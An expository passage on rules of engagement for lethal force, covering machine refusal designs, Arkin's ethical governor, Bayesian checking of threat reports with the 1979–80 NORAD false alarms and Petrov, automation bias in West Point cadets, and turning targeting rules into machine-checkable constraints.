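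The duty to refuse has the same asymmetry as the proposal. It lets a soldier withhold force that his superior has ordered, but not use force that his superior has forbidden. However, it applies only to obvious crimes, and many shots that defeat an order's purpose are lawful. A commander who wants her soldiers to hold fire in those cases must tell them in advance, for example by writing, "I will support anyone who holds fire because he honestly believes a driver is harmless."

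### Machines that refuse

Grimal and Pollard proposed a machine counterpart to the soldier's duty in 2021. Their "robot rules of engagement" would have a machine examine an order in four stages:

1. The machine checks that the order is authentic.
2. It checks whether the target is military, whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive, and whether the attackers have taken all practicable precautions. It keeps repeating these checks as the situation changes.
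3. It compares the order with the customs of war, treaties, military manuals and the rules of engagement, and looks for signs that the person who gave it is acting from revenge or fear.
4. It lets the order go ahead or refuses it.

The machine could refuse in three ways. In a passive refusal, it tells the person who gave the order what is wrong and lets that person give a similar order again. In an active refusal, it rejects the order at once but accepts similar ones later. In a preventative refusal, it rejects the order and blocks similar ones. For a nuclear launch, Grimal and Pollard recommend a passive refusal, because they expect people to keep control of strategic decisions and want the machine to give only "a word of caution".

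They apply the stages to a pilot in a dogfight who decides to fire at an enemy aircraft. The machine might refuse the shot because falling debris would hit troops or civilians whom the pilot could not see through the cloud. They also suggest that such a machine on the Vincennes might have detected the airliner's civil signal if it had used the ship's recorded data instead of the crew's label.

The proposal is a legal design, and Grimal and Pollard do not report building or testing a machine that follows it. They assume future machines capable enough that one could at first sight call them "conscious". Recognising an unauthenticated order is relatively easy, but judging proportionality or detecting that a commander's order is motivated by revenge is far harder. A machine that made these judgements badly would block many justified shots.

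A machine also would not refuse in the sense that Watada did. Arkin explains that roboticists use "autonomy" to mean only that people have delegated decisions to a machine they programmed beforehand. When a machine blocks a soldier's shot, the disagreement is between the soldier and the people who wrote its checks. Those people may have had months to think about the law, but the soldier has the advantage of seeing the target.

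### Who decides when the checks disagree

Arkin's design makes it easier for people to stop fire than to insist on it. Communications of the ACM described two overrides. One works like a large red button marked "don't shoot". The other lets an operator fire after the robot has refused, but only once the robot has explained its refusal and two people have then approved the use of the weapon. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) presented a prototype of the "responsibility advisor", the part of the system that handles these overrides.

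A second approval adds protection only if the person giving it has different evidence from the first. The Vincennes's captain and his superior had the same evidence. A second approval also takes time that a crew under missile attack does not have.

Different tasks therefore need different arrangements. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) propose legal rules in an "if-then" form. The "if" part covers the weapon's mission, where it will operate and how it performs its tasks. The "then" part sets how people and the machine must share control. At the top level of human control, a person selects the target and initiates the attack. At the next level down, software suggests targets and a person chooses among them. A drafter could use the same form to say who settles a disagreement between the checks. For example, a rule could say that if the weapon may strike people in a town, a named officer who has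 seen separate evidence decides.

When the literal conditions forbid a shot that the purpose favours, nobody at the scene should be able to override them. The guard commander can radio a superior who has the authority to change the rule, and that superior can permit fire on the slow car. Purpose can then lead to a killing, but only through a new literal permission from someone who has to answer for it and is less likely to be frightened. If there is no time to call, the guards have only cover, barriers and self-defence. Some of them may die as a result, and a commander who adopts the proposal has to accept that.

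People may treat a machine that can only withhold fire as if it could also permit it. Smith (2017), who studied automated systems that limit lethal force begun by people, warns that the line between systems that start force and systems that restrict it may be unclear. For example, soldiers who know that a monitor blocks unlawful shots may start to fire whenever it does not block them, although its designers never meant it to approve shots. Smith also warns that a bias towards human authority could hinder restrictions on that authority. An army that insists a person must always make the final decision may reject a device that would have stopped its soldiers from shooting at a white flag.

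### The freedom not to fire

The law of armed conflict permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but never requires them to. Shany and Shereshevsky base their case against fully autonomous weapons on this freedom. They accept for the sake of argument that such weapons could follow the law at least as well as people do. Even so, a weapon that fires whenever the legal conditions are met would use all the force the law allows, against every lawful target it finds.

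Shany and Shereshevsky take one example from George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War. He saw an enemy soldier running along a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers. Orwell could lawfully have shot at him but did not feel like it, partly because of the trousers. Others have used such stories to argue that war needs human compassion. Shany and Shereshevsky base their argument on choice itself, including a choice made on a whim, so they do not have to show that soldiers are kind. In their view, a soldier who can still refuse to shoot keeps part of his human dignity, and the person in his sights can still hope to live. Their objection to autonomous weapons does not cover software that only recommends targets, because a person can still reject its advice.

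The best reply, which they report, is the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller's argument that anyone who counts the enemies soldiers spare must also count the civilians soldiers deliberately kill. Suppose soldiers in a campaign would spare ten enemies whom an autonomous weapon would lawfully kill, but would murder twenty civilians whom the weapon would leave alone. Insisting on human choice then leads to ten more deaths overall, and the twenty civilians are no better off because their killers could have chosen otherwise.

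Shany and Shereshevsky partly concede this. They accept that a large reduction in suffering could outweigh their objection, and that the objection would be weaker if a weapon could hold back where the law allows it to fire. But they see few signs that states plan to build such weapons, and note that any restraint would still be programmed in advance. They and Heller therefore differ largely over how much better than people a weapon must be before the loss of choice becomes acceptable.

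An army can avoid much of this dispute by letting a soldier decide whether to shoot at people and giving a machine only the power to stop him. The soldier could still spare a man holding up his trousers, and the machine might prevent some of the murders that concern Heller. The argument from choice barely applies to a gun that shoots down missiles, because a missile carries no one who could be spared.

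## Checking a threat report before it can authorise fire

If headquarters wrongly tells the guard at the checkpoint that the driver of the blue car is a bomber, the purpose of the guard's orders gives him no reason to hold fire. The driver's last protection is a check of the report. Whoever checks it needs to know how often such reports are true, because even an accurate sensor can produce mostly false reports.

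### Why an accurate sensor can be wrong most of the time

Suppose a radar and its software follow 20,000 contacts in a year, and one in 200 is hostile. There are then 100 attackers and 19,900 harmless contacts. The software correctly flags 95% of the attackers, or 95, and mistakenly flags 2% of the harmless contacts, or 398. Only 95 of the 493 flagged contacts are hostile, so a flagged contact has about a 19% chance of being an attacker.

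This figure is the chance that a flagged contact is an attacker. It is easily confused with the 95%, which is the chance that the software flags an attacker, but it also depends on the base rate, the share of all contacts that are hostile. The calculation is quicker in odds. Before the flag, the odds that a contact is hostile are 1 to 199. An attacker is 47.5 times as likely as a harmless contact to set off the flag (95% divided by 2%), so the flag multiplies the odds by 47.5, to about 1 to 4. In a raid where half the contacts are hostile, the same flag gives odds of 47.5 to 1, or a chance of about 98%.

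A second sensor of the same quality helps greatly if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. It will flag about 90 of the 95 attackers and only eight of the 398 harmless contacts, so a contact that both sensors flag has about a 92% chance of being hostile. If the second sensor only displays the first one's data, it flags all 493 contacts again and the chance stays at 19%.

Most real pairs of sensors fall in between. If half of the 398 false flags have a cause that fools both sensors, such as a wrong entry in a shared database, both will flag those 199 contacts and about four of the rest. A contact with two flags then has only a 31% chance of being hostile.

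A second sensor can also clear a contact. If the second sensor is independent and does not flag a contact that the first one flagged, the probability that the contact is an attacker drops from 19% to about 1%. This holds only if the second sensor is working and has the contact in view. The IFF on the Gettysburg was failing, so a missing friendly reply was only weak evidence that a contact was hostile.

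The error rates may be wrong as well. Testers can run a sensor against thousands of airliners but rarely against real attackers, and they may leave out some kinds of harmless traffic. If the false-alarm rate is actually 4% instead of 2%, a single flag is correct only about 11% of the time.

### How likely an attack must be before firing does less harm

The firing threshold from the warship example, *p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*), comes from comparing two expected harms. Here *p* is the chance that a contact is an attacker, *W* the harm from wrongful fire and *M* the harm from a missed defence. Firing does harm only when the contact is harmless, so its expected harm is (1 − *p*)*W*, while holding fire does harm only when the contact is an attacker, which gives *pM*. The two are equal at the threshold.

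If wrongful fire is nine times as bad as a missed defence (*W* = 9*M*), the probability that the threat is real must reach 90% to justify firing. A single flag gives only 19%, which is far too low. Two independent flags give 92%, which is just enough, but two flags from sensors that share half their false alarms give only 31%.

The 92% depends on the guess that one contact in 200 is hostile. If the share is one in 400, the same two flags give 85% and the crew should hold fire. The decision changes at about one in 250, and no watch officer knows the share that exactly, so a result this close to the threshold is a reason to look for more evidence.

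Waiting often does less harm than either firing or giving up. Of the 98 contacts that both sensors flagged, 90 are attackers and eight are harmless. Firing at all of them causes eight wrongful shootings, which do as much harm as 72 missed defences. Suppose the crew instead waits for a third independent sensor of the same quality and fires only if it agrees. The third sensor misses four or five attackers and wrongly flags a harmless contact only about once in every six groups of this size. The total harm is then equal to about six missed defences.

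A real attacker may strike while the crew waits. In this example, waiting is still better than firing at once unless an attacker would have more than about a three-in-four chance of striking first. The chance is well above that for a missile eight seconds from the ship, and well below it for a lorry parked outside the range of its weapons.

The formula also works for milder actions. If taking shelter needlessly does a thousandth of the harm of failing to defend against a real attack, people should take cover whenever the chance of an attack is above about 0.1%. A 19% chance of attack after one flag is therefore ample reason to sound the alarm, turn the ship or send up an aircraft to look, but far too low to justify firing.

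### Why the law does not reduce to a number

Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, observe that discussions of targeting law tend to treat the required certainty as a threshold at which an attacker is "certain enough" to go ahead, and they offer a different way to think about doubt. The formula above shows several reasons why a single number would not be enough.

Anyone who uses the formula can choose the weights. A commander who values the life of one of his soldiers as much as the lives of a hundred strangers gets a threshold of about 1%, and could shoot people who are almost certainly civilians. The law presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, whatever weights the commander prefers.

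The formula also takes *p* as given, whereas the law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. An attacker who is 95% sure and could become 99% sure by safely waiting a minute has not met that requirement if he fires now.

A high base rate can also lead the formula to permit shooting a man solely because of where he lives. Suppose nine out of ten men in a village are fighters and a commander weighs the two errors equally, so that his threshold is 50%. The formula would let him shoot any man there. The law requires him to judge whether this particular man is a fighter. Even if he were certain, he would still have to consider whether the attack would do excessive harm to the people around the man.

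Drafters can still use the formula to compare sensors, decide when an alarm should sound and identify the weights implicit in a proposed rule. They should not print a percentage on a soldier's card, because a soldier can't measure *p*.

### Two kinds of sensor: the false warnings of 1979 and 1980

Cold War officers had to judge reports of an attack on North America, an event with a base rate close to zero. NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for such attacks, convenes a "threat assessment conference" of senior officers when its commander thinks an attack is possible. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, lists five such conferences between October 1979 and June 1980, none of which involved an actual attack.

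In two of the five cases, the sensors had detected something real. A radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon misidentified a rocket body falling out of orbit as a submarine-launched missile. The Soviet Union later launched four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and one seemed at first to be heading for the United States. In the other three cases, the missiles existed only in NORAD's computers.

The largest false attack appeared on 9 November 1979. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, it appeared shortly before 9 a.m. on the computers at NORAD's headquarters, the Pentagon's command centre and a reserve command centre. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, says the screens showed 1,400 missiles. Bomber crews boarded their aircraft, ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. But according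 to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, the radar sites were not seeing any missiles when the warning centre contacted them. Satellite data did not show an attack either, and after about six minutes the leaders decided against retaliation.

Data for a simulated attack had got into the live warning system. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) says that test software had moved into the live display in a way that NORAD could never reproduce. In many accounts, a technician loaded a training tape by mistake, but the Archive calls that a distortion.

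On 3 June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip caused a false warning of a missile attack. NORAD tested its lines to other command posts by sending them attack warnings that listed zero missiles. The chip changed some of the zeros to twos, so the messages reported two missiles and then 200. Bomber crews started their engines. Satellites and radars showed nothing unusual, and commanders called off the alert. The fault returned three days later while NORAD was running its computers to find the cause.

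One of these warnings nearly reached President Carter. His national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, got a call at three in the morning saying that 250 missiles were coming, then a second call saying there were 2,200. He was a minute away from telephoning Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected no launches. The National Security Archive dated the calls to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dated them to 3 June 1980. June is more likely, because the November warning began later in the morning.

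In all three computer failures, people found the error by checking sensors that worked in different ways. Warning satellites detect the heat of a rocket's engine, while radar detects echoes from the rocket itself, and few things cause false alarms in both. In 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, and its system reported a missile attack, but the moon would not register as a rocket engine on a heat sensor. Glare from the sun can cause a false detection by a heat sensor, but it gives radar no object to track.

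The military term for detecting missiles with both heat sensors and radar is "dual phenomenology". *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (Hayes, 2026) examines a partly censored American instruction from 2011, which may since have been replaced. The instruction measures warning coverage by whether both kinds of sensor can detect long-range missiles. It gives its top rating for regional warning only where two satellites can see the whole area from different angles. This "stereo" view helps staff to locate a missile and may expose a glint that is visible from only one direction. But two heat sensors share more weaknesses than a heat sensor and a radar do, and both satellites may send their data through the same ground station.

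The alarms of November and June came from faults in the computers that collected and passed on sensor data, so adding sensors would not have prevented them. Staff needed a way to contact the sensor sites directly. NORAD later moved software testing to a separate site, at a cost of $16 million. It also changed its line-test messages so that they no longer looked like attack warnings, and added programs to check that outgoing warnings matched the incoming data.

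Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told Carter that another fault might someday cause a false alert, but that "human safeguards" would prevent any irretrievable action. The political scientist Scott Sagan was less confident, arguing that officers might have gone further if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same moment or if relations had been worse. That coincidence is easy to imagine, because the Soviet Union had carried out training launches in March 1980. Satellites would have detected real launches while a faulty computer reported an attack, and the two reports would have seemed to confirm each other. In 1985 the GAO told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

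### What Petrov's instructions required

Soon after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet computer that searched satellite data for American launches falsely reported five missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, the command centre near Moscow where the computer was based. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, and according to GBH's *The unsung Soviet officer who averted nuclear war* (2017), hardliners in the Kremlin increasingly expected an American attack.

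Petrov's job was to register apparent missile launches and report them to his superiors. BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) says that he breached his instructions by not reporting them. History Revealed's *The Soviet soldier who saved the world* says that protocol required him to report the detection at once as a confirmed attack. Petrov himself said that his colleagues, who were professional soldiers, would have followed instructions and reported a launch. None of these accounts describes an order for him to launch missiles, which was a decision for others. The text of his instructions does not appear to be public, and it is unclear whether it allowed him to call a detection doubtful.

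Stanislav Petrov treated the warning as a false alarm, though he said in 2013 that he had never been sure at the time. The encyclopedia article *Stanislav Petrov* includes two of his reasons: the message had passed through 30 layers of verification too quickly, and ground radar still showed nothing after several minutes. Starting a nuclear war with five missiles would also have been strange, since it would have left the Soviet Union able to strike back. The usual explanation is that the satellite had detected sunlight reflected from clouds.

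The empty radar screen became stronger evidence of a false alarm as the minutes passed. A ground radar cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon, so an empty screen is almost no evidence just after a launch and becomes good evidence only once a real missile would have come into view. A rule that requires a second sensor should therefore specify when that sensor ought to detect the attacker.

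If History Revealed describes the protocol correctly, the protocol made Petrov present a detection as a conclusion. A better instruction would have let him report that the satellite showed five launches, that radar had not confirmed them, and when radar should be able to do so. He could then have told his superiors everything he knew without disobeying. The National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* says that people credit him with preventing a mistaken retaliatory attack. His superiors might have waited for the radar anyway, so nobody can know how close such an attack came to happening. Even so, a warning system that depends on an officer ignoring his instructions could easily fail when a different officer is on duty.

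### Seven questions for a threat report

A drafter can turn these cases into a short list of questions for checking a threat report. For each question, the drafter also needs to specify what to do when nobody knows the answer, because that will happen often.

| Question | A usable answer | If nobody knows |
|---|---|---|
| Who reported it? | The person or sensor that made the observation | Treat it as a reason to search, not to fire |
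| What did they observe, and what did they infer? | A description without words such as "hostile" | Ask the observer to describe it again |
| How old is it? | The time of the observation, not of the message | Look again |
| Are the sources independent? | A separate path from each source back to its own observation | Count them as one source |
| Has someone excluded friendly and civilian traffic? | A named list, and the time someone checked it | Assume the contact may be on the list |
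| What would show the report to be false? | Something a person or sensor can look for now | Find a different kind of sensor |
| What happens if time runs out? | An action the commander chose beforehand | Take cover and fire only in self-defence |

Suppose a missile battery guarding a port receives a message at 14:10: "Hostile missile boat 30 kilometres out, approaching at 25 knots, two sources." Such a boat could hit the port from 10 kilometres.

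The battery's commander calls headquarters and learns that the report began with a radar operator on a headland. He asks to speak to the operator, who says he saw a fast contact about 40 metres long. "Missile boat" was the operator's guess, and someone at headquarters added "hostile". Similarly, the watchers in Kabul saw a man load containers and reported what they thought was inside. The commander should also ask whether the message is part of an exercise. Under the instruction that Hayes examined, staff are to begin a practice warning with "exercise, exercise, exercise".

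#### The age of the report

The operator saw the contact at 13:58. At 25 knots it has since covered about nine kilometres, so the commander has 14 minutes before it comes within range, not the 26 he would infer from the message. He should first ask for a new position.

Reports about buildings go out of date more slowly, but people are less likely to notice when they do. If 3% of the buildings on a target list change use each year, about 26% of the entries will be wrong after ten years. The entry for the Iranian school was about ten years old. Copying an entry into a new database gives it a recent date even if nobody has looked at the building again. A target list should therefore record the date of the last observation. It should also limit how old that observation can be for each kind of target, since a mobile launcher may move within the hour but a bridge will still be there next year.

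#### Reports counted twice

The second source is a coastguard officer who was looking at the same headland radar on another screen. The commander may put the chance of an attack at 92% if he treats the officer as an independent source, when the evidence supports only 19%. The false attack displayed at three command centres in 1979 likewise came from a single error.

Duplicate reports are common because warning networks create them on purpose. Hayes describes how the American system sends the same data along a fast path and a slower one that is more likely to survive an attack. A computer deletes the second copy. Operators can also report one missile under two track numbers, a "double release" in the instruction's terms, and must cancel one immediately. Duplicates in written intelligence are harder to catch because three agencies may describe the same informant's story in different words,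 so the checker has to ask each agency where it got the story.

#### Known traffic

The harbour office tells the commander that a fast ferry is due at 14:40. It is about 40 metres long, cruises at 25 knots and uses that approach every day. This makes an attack much less likely, though it doesn't prove that the contact is the ferry. The American missile-warning instruction applies the same principle by putting planned domestic and cooperative launches in separate categories.

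#### Looking for evidence against the report

A good test gives different results depending on whether the report is true. If the commander calls "unknown vessel, identify yourself" and hears nothing, he has learned little, because both a ferry crew on another channel and an attacker might stay silent. He could instead call the ferry by name and ask it to turn sharply to port. If the contact turns, it is very probably the ferry. An attacker who is listening could also turn, so the commander should also ask someone on the headland to look at the contact through binoculars.

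He should assign one person to try to disprove the report. Everyone else will be busy preparing for an attack, and few of them will think to call the ferry company.

#### Jamming and deception

An enemy can block information by jamming as well as supply false information. A jammed radio can't receive a friendly reply, so the checker should not treat silence on it as evidence that a contact is hostile. If several sources fail together, the checker should suspect a common cause, such as enemy action or a blown fuse. Crews also need to know when a sensor is down. The 2011 instruction requires regional warning units to report immediately any loss of capability that will last more than two minutes, with its cause and expected repair time. If a participant in a warning call doesn't answer when polled, staff announce "Nothing Heard", which keeps anyone from mistaking the silence for agreement.

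Deception also makes the calculation less reliable. A false-alarm rate of 2% in ordinary traffic doesn't predict how often a decoy built to set off the sensor will succeed. An enemy may want defenders to shoot down an airliner, or may cause so many false alarms that they ignore the real attack. Requiring two different kinds of sensor to agree makes deception harder, since a decoy must give both the right heat and the right radar echo. But deception is still possible, and an enemy who knows the rule can stop the defenders from firing by blinding just one of the sensors.

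#### When time runs out

Commanders should choose the fallback before an alarm, because a frightened crew will otherwise invent one. For a car in a city, the fallback should be to hold fire and take cover. For an object approaching a warship at missile speed in an empty sea, a commander might reasonably choose to fire, provided he has first made sure no friendly aircraft are due.

American practice already varies with the time available. Long-range warnings go to the president and must be "unambiguous". In a regional war, where missiles arrive much sooner, commanders accept more false reports in return for speed. They call this "assured" warning, and troops use it mainly to take shelter, so a false report does little harm. In peacetime an operator must take two separate actions to release a warning, such as pressing a button twice, but in a crisis, when time is short, the site commander may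 reduce this to one. The second action only prevents accidental releases, because an operator who believes a false report will take both.

Precautions can also alarm the other side. After the November 1979 warning, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Reporters later asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and raise their own alert, and an official could not rule it out. The battery commander at the port can take safer precautions by sounding the alarm, closing the harbour and readying his missiles without aiming a fire-control radar at the ferry.

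### A person who only repeats the machine's answer

Many forces rely on a person to check what a machine reports. The check adds nothing if the person only reads the machine's label and agrees with it, as the Patriot crew did when they accepted the system's classification of the Tornado as a missile. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting its advice even when it is good.

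In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested both with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Each cadet saw ten pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds the cadet then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change the answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from nine countries who did the same task in 2022.

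On the easier pictures, where participants could check the answer for themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. For trials in which the AI was wrong, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate rates of 8.3% and 18.2%. Training may explain the difference, but the experiment can't show that. The cadets were also much better at the task, with 77% correct in practice rounds against 52% for the public, where guessing would give about 50%. The difference in switching remained after the researchers allowed for practice scores.

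Cadets paid more attention to how well tested an adviser was said to be than to whether it was a machine. They changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when it was described as still undergoing tests. This habit is sensible if the description is true, but it would mislead a ship's crew if their identification system had passed its tests last year and broken last week.

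The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This figure may be misleading because the cadets' result probably includes many trials in which a cadet already had the right answer, so had nothing to change. Their result is based on 516 trials, which is close to the number of all easier rounds with AI advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that participants' confidence in their first answers could explain some of the apparent aversion.

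They cite the Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion, saying that the ship's system had correctly identified the airliner and the crew rejected the identification. Rear Admiral Fogarty's investigation supports a weaker claim, that the system had recorded data consistent with an airliner but the crew overlooked them.

Real crews may do worse than the cadets, who were not under fire and had to give their own answer before they saw the advice. A missile crew often sees the machine's label first. The experiment also did not test whether people miss a threat when the machine raises no alarm. More accurate machines may make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, in which people made more such errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied.

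Results from civilian work are somewhat more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and were paid to finish quickly. Studies that gave experts a task from their own field found much weaker bias or none. Soldiers checking a threat report are experts with much at stake, but they are often tired and short of time, so a drafter can't assume the result applies to them.

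A drafter can make the human check more independent by copying the order of the West Point experiment. The checker looks at the camera image or the track, records what he thinks the object is, and only then sees the machine's label. If the two disagree, someone has to obtain another observation before anyone fires. This takes longer than approving a label, so it suits a target list or a slow boat better than an incoming missile. A commander can test whether the checkers catch errors by putting false reports into their exercises, on computers not connected to the live warning system.

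## Turning rules into constraints that a machine can check

Software could have rejected the report of the missile boat before it reached the port battery's commander, because the sighting was twelve minutes old. Someone would first have had to set a maximum age for reports, and the radar operator's console would have had to record when he saw the boat. These steps would turn a general instruction to use fresh evidence into a machine-checkable constraint, which is a rule exact enough for software to decide from recorded facts whether a proposed action breaks it. A runtime monitor is software that makes this check before each action takes effect.

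### The ethical governor

Ronald Arkin's ethical governor was an early runtime monitor for a weapon. His team at the Georgia Institute of Technology published a prototype in 2009 and named it after the device James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe speeds. The governor sits between the software that proposes an action and the parts of the robot that carry it out.

The prototype stores each rule as a record with separate fields. The example below is a ban on attacks near cultural sites.

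| Field | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Whether the rule forbids or requires an attack | Prohibition |
| Origin | Where the rule comes from | Laws of war |
| Active | Whether the rule applies on this mission | Active |
| Brief description | A label for the operator | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | The text behind the rule | A ban on attacking buildings dedicated to religion, art or science |
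| Classification | The principle the rule belongs to, which sets the order of processing | Not given in the published example |
| Logical form | The condition the software evaluates | The target has been identified AND the target is near a cultural landmark |

The descriptions help explain to an operator why the governor blocked an attack, but they don't affect the decision. The governor stores prohibitions from the laws of war in a long-term memory, and changing them requires special "two-key" permission. It stores the rules of engagement for one mission in a short-term memory.

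When the robot proposes an attack, the governor works through its checks in a fixed order:

1. Someone has authorised lethal force, there is a military need for the attack, and someone has accepted responsibility for it.
2. The robot has identified the target with at least the certainty that people set before the mission.
3. No active prohibition applies.
4. At least one active obligation applies, such as "Enemy convoys must be engaged".
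5. The software can find a weapon and a release position that break no prohibition and keep the expected harm to others within a limit, which depends on how important the target is.

If any check fails, the robot doesn't attack and returns to its mission. The governor reports which rule prevented the attack so that the planning software or a person can choose another action. If a target has surrendered or been wounded, the governor reclassifies him as a noncombatant and notifies friendly forces to take him prisoner. The governor collects new evidence each time the robot proposes an action.

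Schieman worried about a weapon that treats permission to fire as an order. Arkin's design avoids that confusion by giving the robot no bare permissions. But under the fourth check, an officer who wants the robot to be able to attack convoys has to write that it must attack them, and the robot then fires at any target that passes every check. Only the people who write the obligations keep the freedom to spare a lawful target, which Shany and Shereshevsky value.

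The team demonstrated the governor in a simulation of an uncrewed aircraft, whose control software tried to attack every enemy it identified. In one scenario, the aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, the aircraft found a convoy between a hospital, a crowded block of flats and a parked taxi. The governor rejected weapon release positions that would have damaged either building and chose one that might kill the people in the taxi.

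It accepted that risk because of a table that compares the target's importance, on a scale from one to five, with four levels of harm to civilians. The convoy rated two, which allowed low harm, while a target rated five allowed high harm. The team called these values purely hypothetical, and the table contains only an assumed answer to the hardest legal question in the scenario, which is how many bystanders an attack on the convoy may harm.

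The team also assumed accurate identification in battle. They called this a major assumption, though they believed such identification would eventually be possible. Other software has to supply the governor with a label such as "combatant" and a figure for how certain the label is. The demonstration therefore tested how the governor applies its rules to correct facts. If the cemetery had been missing from the aircraft's map, nothing would have triggered the ban. A governor using the American target database in February 2026 would have had no basis for blocking the strike on the school in Minab, because the database listed the building as military.

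### One rule, line by line

Suppose a remotely controlled gun protects a harbour from uncrewed boats packed with explosives. Its rule reads, "Tonight the gun may fire at a boat in the closed channel if it has been identified as an attack boat and the duty officer has given permission." The drafter turns this into a constraint by giving each part a test that software can run on a boat *b* at a time *t*. The figures in the tests are invented.

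| Part | Ordinary words | What the software tests |
|---|---|---|
| Area | "in the closed channel" | *A*: the last recorded position of *b* is less than 5 seconds old and lies inside the channel's boundary on the chart |
| Time window | "Tonight" | *T*: *t* falls between 22:00 on 3 May and 06:00 on 4 May |
| Identification | "identified as an attack boat" | *I*: a camera and a radar have each classified *b* as an attack boat within the last 20 seconds |
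| Permission | "the duty officer has given permission" | *P*: the log holds a permission for *b* from the officer on duty, less than two minutes old and not withdrawn |

The constraint joins the four tests:

*Fire*(*b*, *t*) → *A* AND *T* AND *I* AND *P*

The arrow means "only if", so the gun may fire at *b* at time *t* only if all four tests are true. The formula never requires the gun to fire, so a gun that never fires satisfies it even when the harbour is under attack. A monitor that enforces this constraint can prevent some wrongful fire but not a failure to defend the harbour.

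Translating a rule into a constraint exposes mistakes that a human reader would correct. If the drafter writes the time window as "after 22:00 and before 06:00" without dates, a program that compares clock times will never let the gun fire, because no time of day meets both conditions. The permission also has to specify the boat, or the officer's approval for one boat will cover the next one too.

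#### What to do with "unknown"

Fog now blocks the camera. The boat is in the channel, the time condition is met and the officer has given permission, but the identification test can't return a result. The drafter can treat the missing result in three ways.

| "Unknown" counts as | If it is a fishing boat | If it is an attack boat |
|---|---|---|
| True | The gun may fire on it | The gun may stop it |
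| False | The gun holds fire | The attack gets through unless something else stops it |
| A reason to ask | The gun waits while someone identifies the boat | The gun waits, and the attack gets through if the answer comes too late |

Asking the officer is usually best if there is time, provided he has to supply the missing fact rather than just give approval. He might send a patrol boat to look, for example. As with any other check of a threat report, the drafter still has to choose what happens if nobody answers.

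Logicians have long had rules for calculating with a third value, "unknown", alongside true and false. If any part of an AND is false, the whole is false, whatever the unknown parts turn out to be. So if the officer has refused permission, the monitor can hold fire without information about the fog. If no part is false but at least one is unknown, the whole is unknown.

The drafter should carry "unknown" through the whole calculation and convert it only at the end, into an instruction to hold fire or to ask. Counting every unknown as false makes the gun hold fire in fog, but it can also let the gun fire when a condition has not been confirmed. Suppose the drafter adds a condition that no friendly boat is within 300 metres. The software tests whether a friendly boat is that close and requires the answer to be false. If a friendly boat's transponder has failed and nobody knows where the boat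 is, "unknown" becomes "false", the condition appears to hold, and the gun may fire.

### Which rules a machine can check

The harbour rule is easy to formalise because software can check three of its conditions using a position, a clock and a log. Identification is harder, but once the sensors have produced a label, software can check that the label exists and is recent. Common rules of engagement fall into three groups.

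| Group | Examples | What people have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable now | The target is inside a boundary; the order has not expired; the evidence is recent; a listed hospital is farther away than a set distance | Keep the sensors, clocks, charts and lists accurate |
| Checkable if a person supplies a judgement | A driver has shown hostile intent; two reports have independent sources; a warning would be practicable | Record who made the judgement, when, and about which target |
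| Resistant | The expected civilian harm is not excessive; attackers have done everything feasible; a gesture means surrender | Make the decision themselves, or keep the weapon out of situations where the question arises |

In the middle group, the machine can check only whether a judgment was recorded. It can confirm that a named officer recorded hostile intent for a particular car forty seconds ago, but not that the officer was right. Requiring the record still has some value. On the Vincennes, nobody had to state which observation supported the label "F-14" before it reached the captain's screen.

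The line between the last two groups is open to argument, and scholars have tried to move it. In 2022 Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, translated parts of Article 57 of Additional Protocol I into formulas. They use *MA* for the military advantage expected from an attack and *IH* for the incidental harm to civilians:

- **Choice of target.** If two targets offer a similar *MA*, choose the one with the lower *IH*.
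- **Proportionality.** An attack is lawful if *IH* / *MA* is no greater than a threshold *p*.
- **Minimising harm.** Among the available options, choose the one with the lowest *IH* / *MA*.

A computer can do all of this instantly once it has the numbers, but the law doesn't specify the numbers or the threshold, and military advantage has no unit. Suppose a staff officer scores the destruction of a radar at 10 and the expected harm at 2, and sets the maximum ratio of harm to advantage at 0.25. The ratio is 0.2, so the attack passes. A colleague could agree on every fact about the radar and the people living near it but score its destruction at 5. The ratio would then be 0.4, and the attack would fail.

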